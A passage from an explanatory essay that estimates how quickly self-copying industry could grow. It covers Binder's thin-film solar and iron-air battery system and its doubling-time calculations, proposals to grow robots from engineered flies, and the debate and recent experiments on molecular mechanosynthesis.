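Binder's design for a solar power system, published in June 2026, is more detailed but covers only energy. With present solar panels, electric power was the clear bottleneck in his model of the economy, so he asked how quickly a system designed for fast copying could generate the energy needed to build another. He developed the design with Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model made by Anthropic.

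The equipment needs to last only one year. The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that each layer can be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one captures infrared, and together they form a tandem cell. Thin coatings of aluminium oxide keep out water, and steel staples hold the film to the ground.

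A square metre of film takes about 4.1 MJ to make, half of it for the plastic. Binder assumes that the film turns 25 per cent of the 200 watts per square metre at a sunny site into electricity, and then deducts a fifth for losses such as dust and heat:

average output ≈ 200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre

panel payback time ≈ 4.1 MJ / 40 W ≈ 1.2 days

Today's silicon panels take about a year, largely because makers build them to survive for decades.

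The system also needs batteries for the night and a power line to carry electricity to its users. Its iron-air batteries store energy by turning iron compounds into metallic iron, and release it when the iron reacts with oxygen from the air. They waste nearly half the energy, but batteries with sealed cells, such as lithium-ion, need roughly ten times as much material to store the same amount. The power line uses aluminium wires on steel towers. The table shows the cost of the full system with a 1,000-kilometre line.

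| Part | Energy to build, per watt delivered (MJ) | Payback time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and power line | 0.572 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.174 | 2.0 |
| **Whole system** | **0.90** | **10.4** |

The panels take 1.8 days here instead of 1.2 because the system needs extra panels to make up for losses in the batteries and the line.

Almost two-thirds of the energy goes into electrical equipment, so the distance between the panels and the users affects the payback time more than the panels do. The payback time would be 4.3 days if the users were next to the panels and 28.4 days if they were 3,000 kilometres away. At 1,000 kilometres, batteries shorten it from 12.3 days to 10.4, because without them the line would have to carry the midday peak and would need about 2.5 times as much wire.

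### From payback time to growth rate

The 10.4 days cover the energy used to make the system but not the energy used to build the factories that make it, and a fast-growing industry has to build those factories too.

Let P be the system's power output in watts and r its growth rate per day. The system has to add rP watts of capacity each day. Building one watt of capacity takes as much energy as one watt supplies in 10.4 days, so growth uses 10.4rP watts of the available power.

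To include the factories, Binder uses each one's payback time, which is 16 days for his aluminium cell. Smelting aluminium accounts for about 3 of the 10.4 days, so it uses about 3rP of power. Building the cells that do this therefore took 16 days' worth of that power, or 16 × 3rP ≈ 48rP watt-days. The number of cells must also grow at the rate r, so building new ones uses about r × 48rP = 48r²P of power.

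Binder adds up the same calculation for all 36 manufacturing processes and gets 154r²P. If all the power goes into growth, then:

r × 10.4 + r² × 154 = 1

r = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) / (2 × 154) ≈ 0.054 per day

doubling time = 0.69 / 0.054 ≈ 13 days

At this rate, 56 per cent of the power goes into making new solar equipment and 44 per cent into making new factories. The factories' share depends on r² because faster growth requires both more factories and a faster increase in their number. If the system doubled every 26 days instead, new solar equipment would use 28 per cent of the power and new factories 11 per cent, leaving 61 per cent for other purposes.

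A process that uses little energy can still slow growth if its factory takes a lot of energy to build. Making the silicon switches accounts for only 0.12 of the 10.4 days, but their factory takes 151 days to break even. The switches therefore contribute about 17 to the total of 154, more than a third as much as aluminium smelting.

Better chemistry would shorten the payback time more than the doubling time. If making each material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the payback time would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4. But if the factories still took as much energy to build as before, the doubling time would fall only from 13 days to about 10.

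### What delays add

The 13-day figure is calculated as if new factories and solar equipment started work immediately. The figures in the last column also include the time needed to process materials and build factories.

| Distance to users | Batteries | Payback time (days) | Doubling time without delays (days) | Doubling time with delays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
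| None | yes | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km | no | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km | yes | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

Batteries lengthen the doubling time slightly when the users are nearby, but a system without them supplies no power at night.

These figures also assume that all the factories are next to each other, but ore deposits, sunny land and factories are often far apart. Carrying materials 1,000 kilometres takes only about 0.3 MJ per kilogram by Binder's estimate, so distance slows copying much more than it raises energy use.

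Materials pass through two or three journeys between the mine and the finished system. If each took 12 days, including loading and waiting, they would add about 30 days. With a delay of τ days, which multiplies every cost by e^(rτ), the equation becomes:

(r × 10.4 + r² × 154) × e^(rτ) = 1

With τ = 30, r is about 0.029 per day and the doubling time is about 24 days. This simplified calculation fits Binder's fuller one. He finds that all four designs could double in about ten days to a month, even with 12 days of delay at every link. Placing factories side by side therefore helps, but doubling this fast doesn't depend on doing it perfectly.

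### Would the film survive outdoors?

Perovskite cells have come close to the efficiency Binder assumes, at least on a small scale. He cites a laboratory record of 28 per cent for a tandem cell made of two perovskites, and expects complete panels to reach 22 to 25 per cent. In 2024 a group led by Nanjing University reported a panel of this type with an efficiency of 24.5 per cent, but it covered only 20 square centimetres. Binder's design needs similar results from film made in long rolls.

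The exact efficiency makes little difference to the payback time. If it were 20 per cent instead of 25, the system would need a quarter more film, and the payback time would rise from 10.4 days to about 10.9.

Durability is a bigger problem, because water, heat and ultraviolet light all damage perovskites. In 2023 researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia reported that a tandem cell kept about 80 per cent of its performance after a year outdoors. That cell combined perovskite with silicon and had protective glass, so it was much sturdier than Binder's film.

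But the film may not need to last a year. In a system that doubled every 13 days, the average panel would be about 19 days old. If panels steadily lost 20 per cent of their output over a year, the system's total output would be only about 1 per cent lower. Even film that failed after two months would slow growth only slightly. A one-year life would matter more once growth slowed.

Needing glass would slow copying much more. A sheet two millimetres thick weighs 5 kilograms per square metre and takes roughly 50 MJ to make, about 12 times as much energy as the film. Adding it would raise the payback time to about 32 days and the doubling time from 13 days to about 25, before delays and without counting the glass factories. The design therefore depends on whether a thin plastic film can protect perovskite outdoors for at least several weeks.

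The batteries are uncertain too, because researchers have tested the proposed catalyst for only hundreds of hours. Binder estimates that simpler catalysts would reduce energy recovery only slightly, from 55 per cent to about 50 per cent.

### How far to trust the 16 days

Binder used another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate the size of each factory and how long it would take to build. A language model can produce a plausible list of parts that omits something important, and nobody has built these factories to check. The 154 in the growth equation and the extra three days for delays therefore rest on weaker evidence than the figures for the energy needed to make steel or aluminium.

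Binder compared the ten most important factories with similar American industries in 2017. Most were one to six times lighter for their output, and two were heavier. The truck fleet was the exception, breaking even 19 times faster than today's trucking industry, partly because he assumed it would run day and night.

He also recalculated the growth rate using the equipment American industry has now, and the doubling time rose from 13 days to 32. This is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the AI model's factory designs, though it still assumes that the film and batteries work.

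The calculation's larger limitation is that it covers only the energy system. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but says robots, vehicles and chips could, because they have longer supply chains and need more advanced manufacturing. In his model of the present economy, output could double only about every five and a half months even if energy were free. To grow much faster than that, the economy would also need new designs for its machine tools, steelworks and other equipment, which Binder has not worked out in as much detail as the energy system.

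## Could machines be grown, or built molecule by molecule?

The designs so far still need furnaces, machine shops and factories, even if the equipment is light and short-lived. Other proposals would replace most of these by growing robots from living cells, or by using molecular manufacturing to build products molecule by molecule.

### Robots made from flies

A reader replying to Davidson and Hadshar on LessWrong suggested growing robots from something like fruit flies. AI systems would design the DNA for fly-sized organisms, which would multiply on cheap feed. Large groups of them would then merge and rebuild themselves into a single body, much as a maggot rebuilds itself into a fly. AI systems running on specialised hardware would control the finished robots remotely.

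In the reader's example, 1,000 organisms weighing a milligram each double every two days. The goal is ten billion robots of 100 kilograms each, which is 10¹² kilograms in total, or roughly the weight of all people and cattle:

doublings needed = log₂(10¹² kg / 10⁻³ kg) = log₂ 10¹⁵ ≈ 50

time = 50 × 2 days = 100 days

The calculation is correct, but half of the growth happens in the last two days. If each kilogram of live organism requires two kilograms of dry feed, the last doubling would require a billion tonnes of feed, or about a third of the world's annual grain harvest.

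Another reader thought biomass would be easy to find, since rice farming alone leaves about a billion tonnes of straw a year, and asked why anyone would then need to breed flies. The proposer answered that the scarce ingredient is cells with the right DNA, and that breeding flies multiplies them. This is a good answer if the flies can digest straw.

Merging the flies is a bigger problem, since each 100-kilogram robot would need 100 million of them. Davidson pointed out that metamorphosis changes one organism at a time, and asked whether anything in nature uses it to combine many. Social amoebae come closest. When they run out of food, up to about 100,000 of them crawl together into a slug a few millimetres long. Unlike these single-celled amoebae, flies would first have to take apart their skeletons, guts and nerves.

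Davidson also noted that larger and more sophisticated animals take longer to reproduce. The proposal partly avoids this problem because only the flies breed, just as worker ants leave breeding to the queen. But the large body still has to form. A fruit fly's metamorphosis takes about four days. If that time grew with the fourth root of mass, as replication time does in organisms, a body 100 million times heavier would need 100 times as long, or more than a year. The proposer expects the process to take days to weeks. Nobody knows whether the fourth-root rule would apply to it, but the proposer's estimate comes from much smaller animals.

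A third reader worried about waste heat. If all 30 kilograms of the robot's dry matter had to be rebuilt over two weeks, at the 10 MJ per kilogram that microbes use for growth, the process would release about 250 watts of heat, roughly two and a half times what a resting person gives off. Heat might therefore slow the merging but probably wouldn't prevent it.

Faults in living robots could take much longer to fix than software bugs. A programmer can correct a bug and run the new version within hours, but a fault in a living robot might not appear until the robot had been working for weeks or months. If each test took two months, designers could make only six rounds of changes a year, however fast the flies bred.

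The proposer would do most of the testing in simulations, which AI systems would first make accurate through the equivalent of 100 to 200 years of human research. A sceptic compared this to forecasting American weather with a model trained only on British data. The proposer replied that the simulations would also draw on basic physics and chemistry. Biologists have simulated the life cycle of a bacterium with about 500 genes, but a fly has about 14,000 genes and many kinds of cell, so the necessary software is a long way off.

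Even if all this worked, the robots would go on to build ordinary mines and factories. The proposal would therefore speed up the supply of labour, which is a small part of what limits growth in Binder's model. With factories running day and night, making robots and computing free shortens the economy's doubling time only from 0.88 years to 0.82.

### What engineers can make from living cells

Existing devices are much simpler. In 2020 researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder made a brick from sand, gelatin and cyanobacteria. They cut it in half and added more sand, gelatin and nutrients, and each half grew into a full brick. After three rounds they had eight bricks. The bacteria multiplied, but people supplied nearly all of the new material and moulded the bricks.

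Living materials can also grow very slowly. In 2025 a team at ETH Zurich reported that a printed gel containing cyanobacteria had captured about 2.6 per cent of its own weight in carbon dioxide over 400 days. Free-floating cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours, but cells packed inside a gel have to share light and nutrients.

The closest thing to a self-copying living robot is the xenobot, a cluster of frog cells less than a millimetre wide. In 2021 researchers at the University of Vermont and Tufts University put xenobots in a dish with loose frog cells. The swimming xenobots swept the loose cells into piles, and in about five days the larger piles became new xenobots. When the xenobots had a C-shaped design found by an AI program, the process continued for up to four generations. Like von Neumann's imaginary machine in its sea of parts, the xenobots only gathered components that already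 existed, and they could not make new cells from food.

Larger devices usually combine living tissue with manufactured parts. In 2025, researchers in Tokyo reported an 18-centimetre hand with a plastic skeleton and strands of cultured human muscle. It could make a scissors gesture while floating in liquid. The muscle tired after ten minutes but recovered within an hour, which a motor could not do. However, the researchers had to grow the muscle and assemble the hand themselves.

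### Can organisms do the work of industry?

Binder objected to copying algae, arguing that they cannot generate electricity, maintain a large, stable structure or move energy over long distances. This is true of microscopic algae, but other organisms can do some of these things.

Structure is the easiest to find in living things. The tallest redwoods exceed 115 metres. Compact bone can withstand a compressive stress of about 170 megapascals, roughly two-thirds of the 250 at which ordinary structural steel starts to deform permanently, and it weighs a quarter as much by volume. Proteins don't have to be strong themselves to make strong materials. If Anyone Builds It gives bone and lignin as examples. Lignin is the stiff polymer in wood, and enzymes help to produce it.

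These structures take much longer to grow than algae take to double. A redwood needs centuries to reach its full height, and an oyster needs a couple of years to grow a shell the size of a hand. Deer grow new antlers in four or five months, and some bamboos grow nearly a metre a day, but both draw on the resources of an existing body or root system. Wood and bone are therefore evidence that biology can make large structures, but not that it can double them in hours.

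Organisms can generate electricity too, but not much of it. An electric eel has thousands of cells in series, each contributing about 0.15 volts. The strongest species reaches 860 volts, in pulses that last about two thousandths of a second. If the current is at most one ampere, the eel can deliver about 215 watts during a pulse, or 0.4 joules per pulse. A square metre of Binder's solar film would supply that much energy every hundredth of a second, all day.

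Organisms move energy mainly as food. Sap carries sugar through a tree at about a metre an hour, so it would take more than a century to carry it 1,000 kilometres. Animals and ships can carry food much faster, and dry wood keeps its energy for years without a battery.

People ran whole economies on firewood, crops and muscle before they used coal, so biological energy can power some kind of economy. But it needs a lot of land. Algae capture at most about 10 watts per square metre at a sunny site. A power station that turned 40 per cent of this into electricity would produce 4 watts per square metre, a tenth of the output of Binder's film, before subtracting the energy needed to dry the algae.

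Several industrial jobs have no good biological counterpart:

- **Making metal parts.** Chitons, a group of molluscs, have teeth hardened with magnetite, but this is an iron oxide. No known organism builds large parts out of metal.
- **Working at high temperatures.** The known upper limit for growth is about 122 °C, far below the temperature of a kiln.
- **Turning large shafts.** Freely rotating parts have evolved only three times, according to If Anyone Builds It, and all three are molecular. A large living wheel would twist the blood vessels that fed it.
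- **Running arbitrary programs quickly.** Transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons, and nobody can load software into a brain.

Organisms could do part of the work, such as making timber, plastics and some chemicals, but the remaining machines would still determine how fast the whole system could replicate.

### The case for molecular machines

Molecular manufacturing would not depend on what proteins can do. The American engineer Eric Drexler made the technical case for it in *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a machine holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot on a surface, so that a bond forms only there. Such machines could build stiff, diamond-like solids, including other machines.

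Diamond is attractive because strong bonds hold it together in every direction. A protein chain also has strong bonds along its length, but it keeps its folded shape mostly through much weaker attractions. Wood has strong links between its polymers, but *If Anyone Builds It* notes that they are sparser and less regular than those in diamond.

The parts could be very small. Drexler's designs include a planetary gear of about 3,500 atoms. His sketch of a robot arm would have needed millions of atoms, but a later design for a similar arm needs only 2,596. The gear and the arm exist only as computer models.

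Their small size is also the reason for expecting fast copying. Suppose a machine contains a billion atoms and can add a million atoms a second to its copy:

copying time = 10⁹ / 10⁶ = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also uses a doubling time of about 1,000 seconds for future molecular replicators. It gives 200,000 seconds for a millionfold increase, but that increase takes about 20 doublings, which at this rate would need only 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. *If Anyone Builds It* gives Drexler's machines a slower doubling time of about an hour and describes his calculations as conservative.

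These speeds are not extreme for something so light. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, a fiftieth as much as *E. coli*. Freitas and Merkle's trend line for living things gives a copying time of about 20 minutes at that weight. Their own assembler design was much slower, though they still expected it to copy itself at least ten times faster than conventional industrial machinery. The 1,000-second figure is therefore a projection for better machines than the one they designed.

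### Would molecular machines work?

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that placing an atom requires control of the other atoms around it. He thought this would take something very like an enzyme, which would limit the machines to the kinds of chemistry that enzymes can do. He had earlier described the problem as fingers that were too fat and too sticky. In *Drexler Smalley Debate*, Drexler replies that his machines would have no such fingers, because they would guide whole reactive molecules rather than grip every atom. This answers the point about fingers, but each reaction still has to work reliably on a real surface.

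Heat makes this harder, because at room temperature every small part shakes. A critic on LessWrong argues that molecular tools must be flexible, as enzymes are, and that a flexible tool would shake too much to place anything accurately. How much it shakes depends on its stiffness:

typical position error = √(kT / stiffness)

An arm with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre would wander by about 0.2 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), more than the length of a carbon bond. One with a stiffness of 25 newtons per metre would wander by 0.013 nanometres. The objection therefore applies to floppy, protein-like arms but not to stiff ones, though someone would still have to build the first stiff arm without using one.

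One reply in a discussion of the LessWrong post *the hard limits of hard nanotech* points out that scanning probe microscopes have positioned atoms at room temperature for decades. These microscopes trace a surface with a tip that may end in a single atom. So heat does not rule out accurate placement, but the tip sits on a large, rigid instrument. A replicator would need an arm small enough to copy quickly and stiff enough to place atoms accurately.

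The LessWrong critic also argues that the machines would need a vacuum, because the chemicals for building diamond react with water and air. Gas would leak in with the raw materials, and pumping it out might take too much energy. Small dry parts would also stick together. Another reader suggests fixing the parts to the walls of a mostly water-filled machine and keeping only a few small chambers empty.

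Emptying such a chamber takes little energy. If it is a thousandth of a millimetre wide, emptying it against atmospheric pressure takes about 10⁻¹³ joules, roughly what a million ATP molecules provide, whereas a bacterium uses about ten billion to copy itself. Leaks are a more serious concern, because the machine would have to bring in raw materials billions of times without letting in much gas.

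The critic adds that nothing can remove carbon from diamond at low temperatures, so a replicator with a diamond shell could not grow. Such a replicator could not divide like a bacterium, but it could build its copy outside itself, as a factory does. Another reply is that dry machines may copy themselves more slowly than bacteria, so living cells could be used for growth and dry machines for products that cells cannot make.

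Jones, the physicist who writes Soft Machines, is less dismissive of the original proposal. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he writes that *Nanosystems* contains no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it. But he regards cell biology as another advanced nanotechnology, with very different design principles. Cells use the shaking and stickiness that would interfere with small rigid machines, and Jones thinks engineers might apply the same principles to synthetic materials.

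He also worries that the manufacturing method would dictate the materials. Injection moulding is fast and cheap, but it works best with plastics, so people end up with plastic knives. Supporters answer that a limited set of materials can be worth having if it is easy to design with. Digital computers waste much of their capacity compared with special-purpose circuits, yet engineers prefer them because they are easier to program. The supporters have a point about fast copying, since fewer materials mean fewer kinds of factory, but the machines would still have to do useful work with those materials.

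### Placing atoms one at a time

Experiments have begun to test the basic chemical step. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors.

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally holds a sharp tip above a flat sample and measures the tiny current between them. The inverted version replaces the tip with a flat silicon chip and scatters tall molecules on the sample below. Each molecule serves as both a tip for imaging the chip and a tool for building on it. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) gives the building site as at least five nanometres on each side. A five-nanometre square of the surface has room for about 170 silicon atoms.

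*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) reports using this method to add pairs of carbon atoms to silicon. Each tool molecule has three legs that attach to the sample, a carbon pair at the top and an iodine atom as a cap. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. Hydrogen covers the silicon chip so that the surface does not react in the wrong places.
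2. The microscope uses electrons to knock off two hydrogen atoms, leaving two silicon atoms ready to bond.
3. With the iodine cap removed, the tool's carbon pair is also ready to bond.
4. The microscope brings the chip and tool together, pulls them apart and tries again at a slightly different depth, until the carbon moves to the silicon.

The tool looks different in microscope images once its end has changed, which helps the operators check the result. They need to check because contact can cause either donation, in which the tool leaves its carbon on the chip, or abstraction, in which it pulls a silicon atom off. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* describes both reactions. A builder could use either deliberately, but an unwanted one would damage the part.

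The carbon experiment ran at 4 kelvin (−269 °C), where thermal shaking is nearly nine times smaller than at room temperature for the same stiffness. The experiment is good evidence that mechanosynthesis can work, but the low temperature makes it weaker evidence for machines that would operate in ordinary surroundings.

*Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes an automated microscope that finds molecules on a surface, plans their paths and moves them into a pattern that imitates graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Its software chose the settings by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Arranging molecules on a surface is easier than bonding them into a solid machine part.

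*From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (2026) points out that automated atomic assembly is more than a decade old, and that one early project made an atomic memory using many thousands of automated moves. It argues that larger structures would need software that can interpret microscope images, correct errors and choose the next step.

Speed may be an even greater obstacle. If a microscope placed one atom a minute without stopping, it would take about 1,900 years to build a machine of a billion atoms. To copy the machine in 1,000 seconds, the microscope would have to work 60 million times faster. Many microscopes could share the work, but they would have to be copied too. Nobody has yet used mechanosynthesis to build a working arm, let alone one that can build another.

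### Energy for a molecular industry

Molecular machines would still need energy. Turning carbon dioxide into diamond takes at least 33 MJ per kilogram, about half as much again as making dry bacteria. If the machines lived on sunlight and captured 40 watts per square metre, like Binder's film:

doubling time ≈ 6.6 days × kilograms of machinery per square metre

To double in 1,000 seconds, the machines could weigh no more than about two grams per square metre, the weight of a layer of diamond half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A layer weighing one kilogram per square metre would need almost a week to double, however quickly its arms moved. Machines with another power source could grow faster, but somebody would have to build that source too.

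Binder also points out that chemical bonds limit how much energy a molecular battery can hold, and that a molecular power line still needs enough conducting material to carry its current. If the machines had to store power for the night and send it across a country, he expects their energy system would still take weeks to double. If they could do all their work where the sunlight fell, the thickness of the solar panels would set the limit, and he cannot rule out a doubling time of several days.
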